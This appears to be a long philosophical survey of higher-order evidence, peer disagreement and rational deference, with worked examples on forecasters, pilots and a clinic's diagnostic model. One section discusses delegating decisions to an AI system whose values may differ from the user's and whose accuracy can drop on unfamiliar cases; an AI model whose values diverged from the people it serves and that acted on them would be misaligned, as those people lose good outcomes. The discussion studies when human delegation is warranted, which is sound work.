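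Kelly nevertheless gave up the pure right-reasons view. If a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and understands her proof correctly, but each of her colleagues independently declares it unsound, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. Kelly's replacement, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, with weights that vary from case to case. Many independent opinions can far outweigh the original evidence. But if a friend says your share of a dinner bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the original evidence far outweighs the friend's opinion.

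In reply to the bootstrapping argument, Kelly says that the Total Evidence View does not justify being 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree with someone, because the evidence will sometimes favor you and sometimes her. Kelly also argues that a person who correctly recognizes what the evidence supports is usually better justified in their judgment than a person who gets it wrong, even if both feel equally sure.

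It may be true that we should trust whoever has read the evidence correctly, but that rule is little help to someone trying to find out whether she is the one who is wrong. A drunk meteorologist and a sober one can both be sure they have read the charts correctly, and if they are, each will follow the rule by trusting herself. The dispute also matters less to a layperson. Kelly accepts that someone who cannot see the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8, can reasonably settle on 0.5.

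### Christensen's Independence requirement

*On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) defends a more general requirement, called Independence, which applies even when nobody disagrees with you. If you get evidence that your thinking about a question may be unreliable, you should assess its reliability in a way that doesn't depend on that thinking. For example, a hospital resident who has been awake for 27 hours and has just worked out a drug dose should not reason that the patient's chart supports this dose, that he chose this dose, and that tiredness therefore hasn't affected him. This is bad reasoning even if the chart does support the dose.

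Independence allows people to use facts about their reasoning, as long as they don't assume that the reasoning was correct. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving argued against Independence with the example of a mathematics test containing decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You are drawn to answer C, then notice that getting C requires counting a 2 twice, and choose A. A friend who is equally good at mathematics chooses C. You can surely conclude that she fell for the decoy, and you seem to use your own mathematics to do so.

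Christensen replies that to dismiss your friend's answer, you need only the fact that you seemed to notice a decoy and she chose it. In general, people who seem to notice a decoy are more likely to be right than people who choose it. To check this explanation, Christensen changes the example so that the test also contains double decoys, which are correct answers that look like decoys. In the past, when you thought you had spotted a decoy and your friend chose it, she was right half the time. Your mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but now you can't dismiss her answer. So the general fact about decoys, not the mathematics, entitled you to dismiss her answer in the original case.

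The same evidence can be legitimate for one purpose and off limits for another. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a friend who is bad at sums involving 7s, and a restaurant bill with three 7s in it. You may treat the 7s as a reason to think she is less reliable than usual with this bill, but you may not work out the right answer from the bill and then judge her less reliable for missing it. Likewise, someone who consults an AI model can take into account that it has done badly in tests on that type of question.

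Kelly objects elsewhere that none of this needs a special principle. If an expert disagrees with you, your total evidence may no longer support your belief, and then you can't use the belief to dismiss the expert. Christensen answers that this doesn't explain why you should lose confidence in an answer when you have seen that some premises entail it. The premises still entail the answer after you learn that an expert disagrees or that you are tired. Independence is a candidate for the missing explanation.

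### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Sometimes the person who has to make the assessment may be impaired, unlike the drunk forecaster's sober listener. In a standard example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99. She does the calculation and concludes, correctly, that she has enough. Then she notices her altitude. Pilots at that height risk hypoxia, which leaves people feeling clear-headed, and they get calculations like hers right only 50% of the time.

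The altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on how well Aisha is reasoning, not directly on how much fuel is in the tank. Many philosophers think she should still drop to about 50% confidence that she can reach Hawaii. It would be reckless to fly out over the Pacific based on her calculation, and she can't defend the calculation by arguing that she got the right answer and must therefore be immune to hypoxia.

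Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that this kind of evidence can, oddly, affect one person and not another, even if both have it. A colleague on the ground who has the same gauge readings and knows Aisha's altitude can do the calculation and be confident that she has enough fuel. Before takeoff, Aisha would also have said that these readings would mean she had enough fuel, whether or not she was short of oxygen when she saw them. But in the air, she has to set aside a good argument that she may understand perfectly well.

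Aisha's argument is still good, but she can't trust herself to tell. Ordinary evidence against a belief works differently. If a scientist learns that a power surge has disrupted her instrument, neither she nor anyone else still has a good argument from its reading to her conclusion.

Some people doubt that she should lose any confidence. Christensen asks them to imagine working out a dose for a critically ill patient and then being told that they have taken a reason-distorting drug. Most would think it wrong to write the prescription without asking a colleague to check the dose. If it is wrong, that is because they should now be less confident in the dose.

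### Matching credence to expected reliability

A simple rule for such cases is that your credence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would independently expect of your reasoning. Roger White discussed a rule of this type in 2009, and Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defended a version in 2015. Miriam Schoenfield, who named the approach calibrationism, criticized it the same year.

In an example from Christensen, Alicia reasons from two well-supported claims about people's birthdays to a third, and becomes 99% confident of it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that distorts complex reasoning about birthdays. She knows from past use of the drug that when she becomes highly confident about such problems under its influence, she is wrong 30% of the time. She should therefore ignore how well the first two claims support the third and lower her credence to about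 0.7, the probability that the third is true given that someone in her condition became highly confident of it.

The adjustment can also go upward. Suppose a hiker looks at the weather data and estimates a 50% chance of rain, then learns that she is habitually too optimistic about the weather. She should become more confident that it will rain.

Impairment can also affect some kinds of reasoning and not others. Christensen describes a doctor, Freny, who uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complex statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complex statistical thinking. She can remain confident in ruling out the first disease but not the second. An overall rating of her reliability would be too low for the first conclusion and too high for the second.

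The rule needs some care if "reliability" means how often you reach the right answer, whichever answer that is. Suppose your reasoning is right 70% of the time in this sense. If you start out 50% confident of a claim and then judge it to be true, you should end up 70% confident. But if you start out 80% confident, Bayes' theorem gives

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

If your reasoning is no better than chance, your credence should stay at 80%, where it started. Aisha goes back to 50% only if she was 50% confident before she looked at the gauges.

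Formulations of the rule also differ in which conclusion it applies to. Suppose a pilot is 80% reliable, the gauges support having enough fuel, and she mistakenly concludes that she doesn't have enough. White's formulation applies the rule to the conclusion she drew, so she should be 80% confident that she is short of fuel. Sliwa and Horowitz's applies it to the conclusion her evidence supports, so she should be 80% confident that she has enough. White's version makes it too easy to hold a rational belief, because even a blunder can produce one if the person knows her average reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz's version avoids this, but a pilot who has misread the gauges can't tell that she should apply the rule to the opposite conclusion. Schoenfield's 2015 criticism posed roughly this dilemma.

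A listener who can't read the gauges has only the pilot's stated conclusion to go on, so he has to weigh that conclusion by how reliable she is.

### Objections to giving up a well-supported belief

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that no consistent set of rules could require Aisha to lose confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simple version of the problem. If Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after she notices her altitude. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must believe that she has enough fuel, but the view that she should lose confidence requires her to suspend judgment.

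One could add an exception to the rule for people who may be hypoxic. But Aisha might then get evidence that she is bad at applying the amended rule, and the problem would return. Another option is a single enormous rule that gives the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks such a rule would be too complex for anyone to grasp. And if it can be immune to doubts about one's reasoning, it is unclear why the original rule could not be too. Darren Bradley has defended the enormous rule. Christensen instead accepts that Aisha must fall short of one ideal, believing what her evidence supports, to respect another.

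Lasonen-Aarnio and others prefer to let each kind of evidence affect only beliefs about its own subject. On this view, Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, and also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Horowitz objects that this combination would allow bootstrapping. After many such flights, Aisha could count all her conclusions as correct, credit herself with a superb record, and decide that she had never been hypoxic. A view that allows this seems an unsafe way to judge anyone's impairment.

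Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* argues that the equal weight view undermines itself. Apollo and Telemachus disagree about whether an injured baseball player will be fit for tonight's game. Apollo's credence is 0.7, which is what their evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo accepts the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. But Telemachus and another of Apollo's peers reject the view, while Apollo and a fourth friend accept it, so by the view's own standard Apollo should be only 50% confident that it is true. He is then like someone with two equally trusted advisors, one recommending a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.7. It seems he should settle on 0.6, but the equal weight view still requires 0.5.

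If Apollo applies the view to the dispute about the view itself and adopts the result, his opponents will reject that step too. If he keeps splitting the difference with people whose credence in the view is zero, his own credence will fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and then toward zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga later responded by exempting the principle from its own scope, arguing that a person's most fundamental methods have to support their own use. Christensen thinks Apollo should keep following the principle even while he doubts it, and accepts that Apollo will then have beliefs he suspects are irrational. Both replies have drawbacks, but the argument applies only to disagreements about the principle itself, so it is no reason to ignore a forecaster's drinking when you assess her forecast.

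Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines the seemingly natural remedy of treating one's own reasoning as an instrument. This approach works well for eyesight. Suppose you are 50% confident that a wall is red. It looks red, so your confidence rises. Then you learn that your color vision is no better than chance, and you return to 50%. You have conditionalized at every step, treating the wall's appearance as an instrument's reading.

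For the pilot, the reading would be her judgment that the gauges support having enough fuel. If hypoxia makes that judgment worthless, she should return to the credences she had before reasoning, both about what the gauges support and about the fuel. To end up at 50% about the fuel, she must have started at 50% about what the gauges support. Then she should be only 50% confident that she has enough fuel when she first sees the gauges, so the gauges by themselves don't support either answer. If she realizes this, she can't sincerely judge that they support one of them, so she has no judgment to use as a reading.

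Schoenfield concludes that the instrument model fails if Aisha is supposed to be uncertain about what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield sketches an alternative that separates what a person would say immediately from what she would say after careful thought. At first Aisha has no immediate answer about what the gauges show, but she trusts whatever answer she will reach by thinking carefully. When she learns about the hypoxia, she stops trusting that answer. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people do, not as a theory of ideal rationality. Julia Staffel's *Unfinished Business* (2025) also tries to solve the problem by distinguishing the attitudes a person holds while still thinking something through from those she holds when she has finished.

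These difficulties arise because Aisha has to assess the same reasoning she is using. Schoenfield notes that standard Bayesian methods easily handle evidence from an unreliable friend or thermometer. A sober listener can treat the forecaster's announcement like a thermometer reading and correct it for her expected errors, without facing these difficulties.

### When too much is in dispute

Independence is easy to satisfy when the disputed question is narrow. If you and a friend disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, you can rate her by her training and her record on other problems, neither of which depends on the answer to this one. Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally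 ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions.

So if Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she will still think Beth is likely to be wrong about it. Beth is not her peer on the question, and Ann can keep most of her confidence. Elga uses this to answer the objection that the equal weight view would make everyone suspend judgment about everything controversial. In practice, under this view, people should defer most to advisors who already agree with them on related matters.

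One objection is that Ann shouldn't count those other answers against Beth, since they are in dispute too. She should instead judge Beth's reliability with the whole group of questions set aside. Elga replies that once Ann sets all that aside, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. It is like asking how confident you are that Jennifer Lopez dated Ben Affleck, setting aside your belief that the Earth exists. Ann may still think Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but Ann's view of whether those skills make someone a good judge of ethics is part of her moral outlook, so she has set that aside too.

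This reply shows that the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to suspend judgment, but it doesn't show that she is right to stay confident. She has no independent rating of Beth. Christensen suggests that people are entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default, and that they should give it up only to the extent that they have independent reason to trust the person who disagrees. That would let both Ann and Beth keep their opinions, but a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what other people believe could claim the same entitlement. Someone who disagrees with an AI model across a wide range of moral questions faces Ann's problem, and has even less idea what skill at other tasks shows about moral judgment.

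Elga allows that less extreme disputes call for deference. If Ann and Beth agreed on most of politics and ethics and differed only over abortion and a few related questions, Ann might well count Beth as a peer, or nearly one, and should then take her disagreement seriously.

The same view gives a graded version of Reflection for people who trust their past or future selves only to some extent. Suppose you have just reconsidered a philosophical theory you accepted years ago and would now reject it. On this view, you should set aside your old conclusion and your new thinking, and ask which self you would expect to be right in a disagreement of this sort. You may have become sharper, learned something relevant, or caught a clear mistake in your old reasoning. The more likely your past self was to be right, the more weight the old opinion deserves.

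Bob can do the same in advance with his midnight confidence that he is fit to drive. If he thinks his drunk self would be right in only one in fifty such disagreements, then he should now be only 2% confident that he will be fit to drive, even if he expects to feel confident at midnight. He can reach this figure because he and his midnight self agree about nearly everything else, including how badly people drive when drunk.

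When a person changes in ordinary ways, their earlier and later selves have much in common, so each should give the other's opinions considerable weight. After a religious conversion or a scientific revolution, they may have much less in common, and Elga thinks mutual distrust may then be inevitable. Briggs describes an agnostic who wonders whether four years at William James University would improve her judgment or ruin it. The agnostic and the graduate she would become may not share a standard for answering that question.

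## When to let an advisor decide

You can correct a forecast for the forecaster's expected errors only if you hear the forecast. A farmer who pays someone to decide when to cut the hay may never learn how likely that person thinks rain is, so the farmer has to judge in advance whether to leave the decision to them. Philosophers came to this question while trying to explain how anyone can defer to an expert who doubts her own expertise.

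### Experts who doubt themselves

Suppose Nora and Omar both forecast the weather for your town. You would like to defer to the better forecaster, but nobody knows which of them that is. Nora is 70% confident that she is, and Omar is 60% confident that he is. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) use these credences in an abstract example with two possibilities in *Deference Done Better*. They call an expert *modest* if she is less than certain that her own opinions are the expert ones. The better forecaster is therefore modest, whether it is Nora or Omar.

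Reflection fails here. According to Reflection, if you suppose that the better forecaster is 70% confident that Nora is the better forecaster, you should be 70% confident of that too. But only Nora has that credence, so you should be certain that she is the better forecaster. Similarly, if you suppose that the better forecaster is 40% confident in Nora, you should be certain that the better forecaster is Omar.

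The conflict arises with every modest expert. She is not certain that she is the expert, but if you suppose that she is, you must be certain of it. So you can't satisfy Reflection if you think the expert might be modest.

That is a serious restriction, because sensible people are often modest. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously has to be. If you were certain that you had read your evidence correctly, and an equally capable colleague with the same evidence was less confident than you, you could assume she had made a mistake and ignore her opinion. Her opinion can reasonably move you only if you were already unsure what your evidence supported.

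Self-doubt affects an expert's other opinions too. Say Nora would put the chance of rain at 90% if she knew she was the better forecaster, and at 50% if she knew Omar was. She is 70% confident that she is, so she announces 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is 78%. If you suppose that she is the better forecaster, you are supposing something she doesn't know, so her 78% is too low for you.

Hall, Elga and others have therefore defended a revised principle, New Reflection:

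P(H | expert has P′) = P′(H | expert has P′).

You adopt the credence the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert, which in Nora's case is 90%. This is the guru formula again, with the fact that she is the expert as the extra information.

New Reflection allows for modesty, but it also allows you to defer to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose Nora and Omar admire each other, so that each is 80% confident that the other is the better forecaster. You think each is equally likely to be better. Whoever is better is therefore 80% confident that the other one is. You still satisfy New Reflection, because if you suppose that Nora is better, you are certain that she is, and she would be certain too if someone told her. The same is true of Omar.

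If you let the better forecaster place a $1 bet for you on which of the two is better, you are sure to lose the dollar, because that forecaster will bet on the other one. If you choose for yourself, you will break even on average. Dorst and colleagues accept that some experts, such as the objective chances, may never have credences like these. But they object that a theory of deference should imply that you are not deferring to someone who does have them, and New Reflection doesn't imply this.

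New Reflection gives good advice when you hear the expert's credences. If you learn that the better forecaster is only 20% confident in Nora, you can work out that it is Nora, just as you can reverse the figures of a forecaster who reads her charts backward. The harm comes from letting the expert act on her own credences.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means being willing to base your decisions on her credences. You defer to her if, for every set of options, you expect the policy of choosing whichever has the highest expected payoff on her credences to do at least as well as any single option you could pick now. The payoffs are yours, so she contributes only her opinions about the facts. You make the comparison using your present credences, not the ones you would have after hearing hers.

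A modest expert can pass this test. In the first version of the Nora and Omar example, you might give each a 50% chance of being the better forecaster. If Nora is better, she is 70% confident of the truth, and if Omar is better, he is 60% confident of it. Either way, the expert is closer to the truth than you are, so you should be happy to let the expert bet for you. The mutual admirers rightly fail the test.

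You can also fail to defer because your own opinion is too extreme. If you were 80% confident that Nora is the better forecaster, you would want to spend $75 on a ticket that pays $100 if she is, but neither she nor Omar would buy it for you. To defer, your credence has to lie within the range of credences the expert might have, much as van Fraassen said a person's present opinion must lie within the range of their possible future opinions.

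Checking every possible decision is impractical, so Dorst and colleagues looked for a condition on the opinions themselves. It uses estimates. Your estimate of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit on a bet, is the average of its possible values weighted by your credences. Write E(X) for your estimate of a quantity X and E′(X) for the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. You *totally trust* her if, for every quantity X and every number t,

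E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Supposing she expects at least an inch of rain, for example, you should expect at least an inch too, though you don't have to match her figure. Applying the inequality to the negative of X gives the corresponding rule for "at most".

Using a threshold instead of an exact figure allows for modesty. If you suppose that the better forecaster is at least 70% confident in Nora, you become certain that it is Nora, which meets the 70% threshold.

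Suppose you must choose between a gamble X and a sure payment of t dollars. If you let the expert decide, she gambles whenever she expects X to be worth at least t, and otherwise takes the money, which you could have taken yourself. So delegating is at least as good as taking the money if, in the cases where she gambles, you also expect X to be worth at least t, which is the Total Trust inequality. If the inequality fails for some X and t, you should make that decision yourself, though the payment may need a small adjustment for this to hold.

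The proof takes more work for decisions with many options, but the idea is simple. Suppose you expected some fixed option to beat the policy of letting her choose. Dorst and colleagues show that there would then be an option she picks while expecting it to beat whatever she picks. A modest expert can make this mistake because she is unsure which option she will pick. But the true difference is zero, because the option and her pick are the same. Given that her estimate of the difference is that high, yours is therefore zero, which violates Total Trust.

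The condition has to cover quantities and not just claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a rule called Trust, which says that you should be at least t confident of one claim, supposing that a second claim is true and that the expert is at least t confident of the first given the second. Dorst guessed that satisfying Trust was equivalent to being willing to let the expert decide, but a counterexample showed that it isn't. Suppose there are three possibilities, to which you give credences of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays $29 in the first, loses $3 in the second and loses $13 in the third, so you expect to lose 26 cents. The expert's credences are either 45%, 10% and 45%, or 15%, 70% and 15%, or 30%, 10% and 60%. She therefore expects to make $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, and will accept the gamble in every case. You should not let her decide, even though you satisfy Trust for every pair of claims.

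### Expecting the advisor to be more accurate

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure, such as squared error, is reasonable if each person expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular figure, so she has no incentive to report a figure she doesn't believe.

One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. Choosing which estimate to hold is a decision, with accuracy as the payoff. If you would let the expert make every decision for you, you would let her make this one, and she would choose her own estimate. So you must expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours.

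An overconfident advisor can have a better average score than you and still be the wrong person to make a particular decision. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, your credence that it will rain is 40%. Half the time the advisor agrees with you, and on those days it never rains. The other half she announces 90%, and it rains on 80% of those days. You expect her average squared error to be 0.165, against 0.24 for yours. But suppose she decides for you whether to buy an $85 ticket that pays $100 if it rains. She will buy it whenever she is 90% confident, and you expect to lose an average of $5 each time, whereas you would have refused it. A measure that gave most weight to being on the right side of 85% would rank your estimate above hers, so you don't expect her to be more accurate on every measure.

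Some philosophers think that squared error is the only correct measure of inaccuracy. If they are right, expecting an advisor to be more accurate than oneself is not enough to justify letting her decide. Dorst and colleagues find it natural to explain delegation by expected accuracy, and treat this as a reason to accept many measures of inaccuracy. A person choosing an advisor doesn't need to settle that dispute, but should ask how the advisor performs near the level of confidence at which the decision changes.

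Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves the equivalence more directly, using a measure of inaccuracy devised by Jason Konek. The measure scores a whole set of credences by the gambles they would lead someone to accept. Each losing gamble accepted and each winning gamble refused counts for the amount at stake. Inaccuracy is the total loss from these bad decisions over all gambles, with some gambles weighted more than others.

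Dorst and colleagues also worked out which experts anyone could totally trust. Each person who might be the expert must hold credences that are a mixture of what she would think if she knew she was the expert and what the other candidates think. Nora's 70% credence in herself passes, since it is halfway between the 100% she would have if she knew and Omar's 40%. When she and Omar admire each other, she fails, because her credence in herself is 20% and the mixture would have to lie between Omar's 80% and 100%.

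### Trust on one subject

Few people would let a weather forecaster make every decision for them, because they trust her about the weather but not about share prices. To trust someone on one subject, you need to satisfy the Total Trust inequality only for quantities settled by that subject. You must also satisfy the matching rule for "at most", which no longer follows automatically.

This limited trust differs from Reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. The essay *Local Trust* gives the example of a forecaster called Alice, who is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% confident of rain. Over 300 days, her record would look like this:

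| Her credence in rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 100 | 70 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 |
| 0% | 60 | 0 |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so your credence in rain is 40% before you hear from her. She is at least 75% confident on 120 days, and it rains on 90 of them, so if you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, your credence rises to 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, it rises to 70%. She is a little overconfident at that level, so you don't reflect her opinion. But you do trust her about rain, because whenever you learn that her confidence is at least some threshold, your credence is too, and the same holds for "at most". When she is at most 25% confident, for instance, it rains on 30 days out of 180, or about 17%.

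Suppose that every day someone offers a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, always at the same price. At $60, you would refuse on your present credence and make nothing, while Alice would buy on 120 days and make an average of $6 a day over the whole period. At $72, she would still buy on those 120 days but make $1.20 a day. You could do better at that price by correcting her forecasts. Knowing that her "75%" means 70%, you would buy only on the 20 days when she is certain and make $1.87 a day. At any fixed price, letting Alice decide is at least as good as relying on your present credence, and correcting her forecasts is at least as good as letting her decide. People still delegate because they lack the time to hear each forecast or the records to correct it.

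Suppose that Alice's judgment gets worse, so that it rains on only 60 of the 100 days when she is 75% confident. Your credence in rain before hearing from her is now about 37%. Conditional on her being at least 75% confident, it is only 67%, so you no longer trust her in the technical sense. At $72 a ticket, letting her decide loses you $2.13 a day, and you would do better to rely on your present credence. But you can still make $1.87 a day by listening to her and deciding for yourself, buying only when she is certain.

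She is still fit to make other decisions. At $60 a ticket, letting her decide makes you $2.67 a day, compared with nothing if you rely on your own credence. She does worse than you only at prices between about $67 and $75. If you think the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, you can expect to make $6.72 a day by relying on your own credence, $10.21 by letting her decide and $10.58 by correcting her. An impaired advisor can therefore fail the strict test and still be a good choice on average. You can judge her for a single decision by finding the confidence at which the right choice changes, then checking how often she has been right when she was at least that confident.

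Excessive caution does not cause the same trouble. In a discussion of the Alice example, an author of *Local Trust* describes an expert whose credence in rain is always 60% or 40%. It always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%, and your own credence is 50%. She is badly underconfident, but you can safely let her bet for you because she always leans the right way. You would make much more, though, by hearing her credence and betting yourself. If a ticket that pays $100 when it rains costs $70, she never buys one, while someone who heard her credence would make an average of $15 a day.

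All this assumes that the bets don't depend on Alice's state of mind. When the original Alice is 75% confident, she is right 70% of the time. Suppose a dealer sells $72 tickets that are valid only on days when she is exactly 75% confident. She would buy all 100 and lose $200. If an advisor who was certain of her own standing also had to handle bets like this, you could totally trust her only if you reflected her. The same problem arises without a dealer if your hardest decisions tend to come up when the advisor is at her worst, because her average record will make her look more reliable than she is on those decisions.

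### Deferring claim by claim

In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow uses "local" in a different sense, to mean deferring to an expert on each claim separately. Deferring globally means adopting all her credences on the supposition that those are exactly the credences she has. The distinction matters for Reflection because a listener usually hears one forecast, not everything the forecaster believes.

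Even if you should match an expert's credence in any single claim when that is all you learn, you shouldn't always match her credences when you learn all of them, as an example from Haim Gaifman shows. There are three possibilities, 1, 2 and 3, which you think equally likely. The expert always gives half her credence to the true one and half to the next in order, with 1 following 3. If you learn only that she is 50% confident that the truth is 1 or 2, you can infer that the truth is 2 or 3, so you should also be 50% confident that it is 1 or 2. You should likewise match her credence in any other claim if that is all you learn. But if you learn that her credence is divided between 2 and 3, you can tell that the truth is 2, so you should be certain of 2 even though she is only 50% confident of it.

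Gallow proves that the two kinds of deference differ only for experts whose credences run in a circle like this, with exactly half on the truth. Even for these experts, if you add a fair coin toss unrelated to the original question, and the expert treats it correctly, you can no longer defer to her even claim by claim. Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference. The result doesn't apply to trust limited to one subject, where trusting someone can be very different from reflecting her, as in Alice's case.

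### Delegating to an AI system

So far the advisor has used her own credences to pursue your aims. An AI system may also have aims that differ from yours and be able to do things you can't. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person should delegate to a system given its accuracy, its values and its reach (the range of problems and actions open to it). The person may be unsure about all three.

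If the system shares your values and faces the same problems, the earlier result applies, and you should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if you totally trust it. The main new theorem covers a system whose values may differ from yours. Let u stand for your values and v for the system's, and let K be the fact that it has the particular credences and values it has. The theorem states that you should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for any two actions a and b and any K that might be true,

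if E(u(a) | K) > E(u(b) | K), then E′(v(a)) > E′(v(b)).

In other words, once you knew exactly how the system thinks and what it aims at, it would have to share all your strict preferences. So if the system considered one event more likely than another, you would have to consider the first at least as likely as the second.

This is close to perfect agreement. The proof shows why so much agreement is needed by using decisions that matter only when the system has one particular set of credences and values, like the tickets valid only on Alice's 75% days. If you and the system would disagree in that situation, you should make such a decision yourself. The theorem also assumes that the system is certain of its own credences and values and always maximizes expected payoff according to them. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real neural networks rarely fit these assumptions. They argue that if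 broad delegation is this demanding with an orderly and transparent agent, it will be harder with an opaque one.

Limited delegation requires much less. Suppose you will face gambles that you can accept or refuse, and you have some idea of which are likely to come up. Herrmann and colleagues adapt Konek's measure to define the expected loss from a way of deciding, D, as

L(D) = Σ P(w) × ∫ |g_w| dμ(g).

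Here w is a possible state of the world, g_w is what the gamble g would pay you in that state, and μ describes how likely each gamble is to come up. The integral covers only D's mistakes, which are accepting losing gambles and refusing winning ones. If you and the system face the same gambles, you should delegate when its expected loss is no greater than yours.

One of their examples shows that an agent's extra information may not make up for its different values. A box holds −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely, and you can take what is inside or leave it shut. On your own, you would always open it and average $2. An agent would learn one amount that is not in the box before deciding for you. If it shared your values, you would average $2.33 by delegating. But half the time it values opening the box at $4 more than you do, and half the time at $3 less. Delegating then averages only $1.92,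 so you would do better to decide yourself.

An agent's greater reach can instead favor delegating. In another example, the agent has the same beliefs and values as the person but can choose from five boxes, while she can choose from only three. The two extra boxes contain only gains. She averages $0.67 when facing one of her three boxes at random, and the agent averages $1.90 when facing one of its five. She should delegate, even if the agent charged her a dollar. But greater reach can make things worse if the extra options are bad.

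When the two face different problems, as here, Herrmann and colleagues score each by subtracting the gains from good gambles accepted from the losses, and recommend delegating if the system's score is no higher than the person's. This rule can mislead because it counts every missed opportunity as a loss. Suppose you have no opportunities, and the system is repeatedly offered a free $10 but accepts only 40% of the time. Its expected loss from missed offers is $6 and its expected gain is $4, so it scores $2 and you score zero. Under the rule, you wouldn't delegate, and would give up an average of $4 per offer. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem.

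### When accuracy falls on unfamiliar cases

The loss formula can show how a change in the cases reverses a decision to delegate. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a disease. Each missed case is a loss of 4 points, and each needless treatment is a loss of 1. The doctor judges 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones correctly. An AI model does better than the doctor on scans from the machine it was tested on. Then the clinic buys a new scanner, on which signs of the disease look fainter. The doctor adapts and does as well as before, but the model now misses half the ill patients.

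| Who decides | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Correct decisions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, either scanner | 40 | 160 | 800 | 320 |
| Model, old scanner | 10 | 80 | 910 | 120 |
| Model, new scanner | 100 | 40 | 860 | 440 |

The clinic should let the model decide when it uses the old scanner, but leave the decision to the doctor when it uses the new one. With the new scanner, the model is still right more often than the doctor, in 86% of cases against 80%, but its mistakes now do more harm. The loss would be the same if the model recognized the disease well but its training had given too little weight to missed cases, so the decision to delegate is the same whether the errors come from bad judgment or bad values.

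If the clinic uses both scanners, letting the model decide every case is better than letting the doctor decide every case as long as fewer than five in eight patients go through the new machine. With an even split, the loss is 280 if the model decides every case and 320 if the doctor does. It falls to 220 if the model decides only the scans from the old machine and the doctor decides the rest. Developers can train systems to divide decisions in this way, case by case.

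The clinic can make these comparisons only if it knows the model's error rates on the new scanner. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person who faces the same choice repeatedly could learn whether to delegate by trying both options and tracking the results. In their simulations, this reliably found the better policy when payoffs did not vary much. They recommend it only where stakes are low, and the clinic would be learning which cases the model misses by sending those patients home untreated.

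The model's advice is still useful on the new scanner. Of the 140 patients it would treat, 100 (71%) are ill, compared with 20% of patients overall. If the doctor treats everyone whom either she or the model would treat, and their errors are independent, she will miss only 20 ill patients and treat 192 healthy ones, for a loss of 272. That is lower than the loss from relying on the doctor alone, and much lower than the loss from relying on the model alone.

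## Combining the advisor's opinion with one's own

The doctor with the new scanner has two opinions, her own and the model's, as does anyone who knows a little about a subject and consults someone who knows more. Once you have rated an advisor and heard the advisor's opinion, you can let it replace your own reasons, average it with your own opinion, or treat it as evidence and work out what it supports. These rules sometimes give the same answer, but they lead to different errors when the rating is out of date.

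### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that when a legitimate authority tells people what to do, its directive replaces their own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. On her view, called preemption, if you recognize someone as an authority on a question, you should believe what they believe because they believe it, and stop counting your own reasons for or against it.

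The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a forecaster's rain predictions are right on 90 days out of 100, yours are right on 70, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You will disagree on about 34 days, and she will be right on 27 of them. If you always adopt her prediction, you will be right on 90 days. If you stick to your own in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you will be right on only 80.

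Arnon Keren and Jennifer Lackey have objected that a listener could do better than the authority by suspending judgment in some disagreements, or by keeping her own view when she is certain that the authority is wrong. This works only if she can tell which disagreements to treat this way. If her certainty does identify the authority's mistakes, she is the better judge in those cases. The track-record argument therefore shows that a listener shouldn't override a better judge at random, but it gives her no reason to ignore signs that the authority's judgment has become worse.

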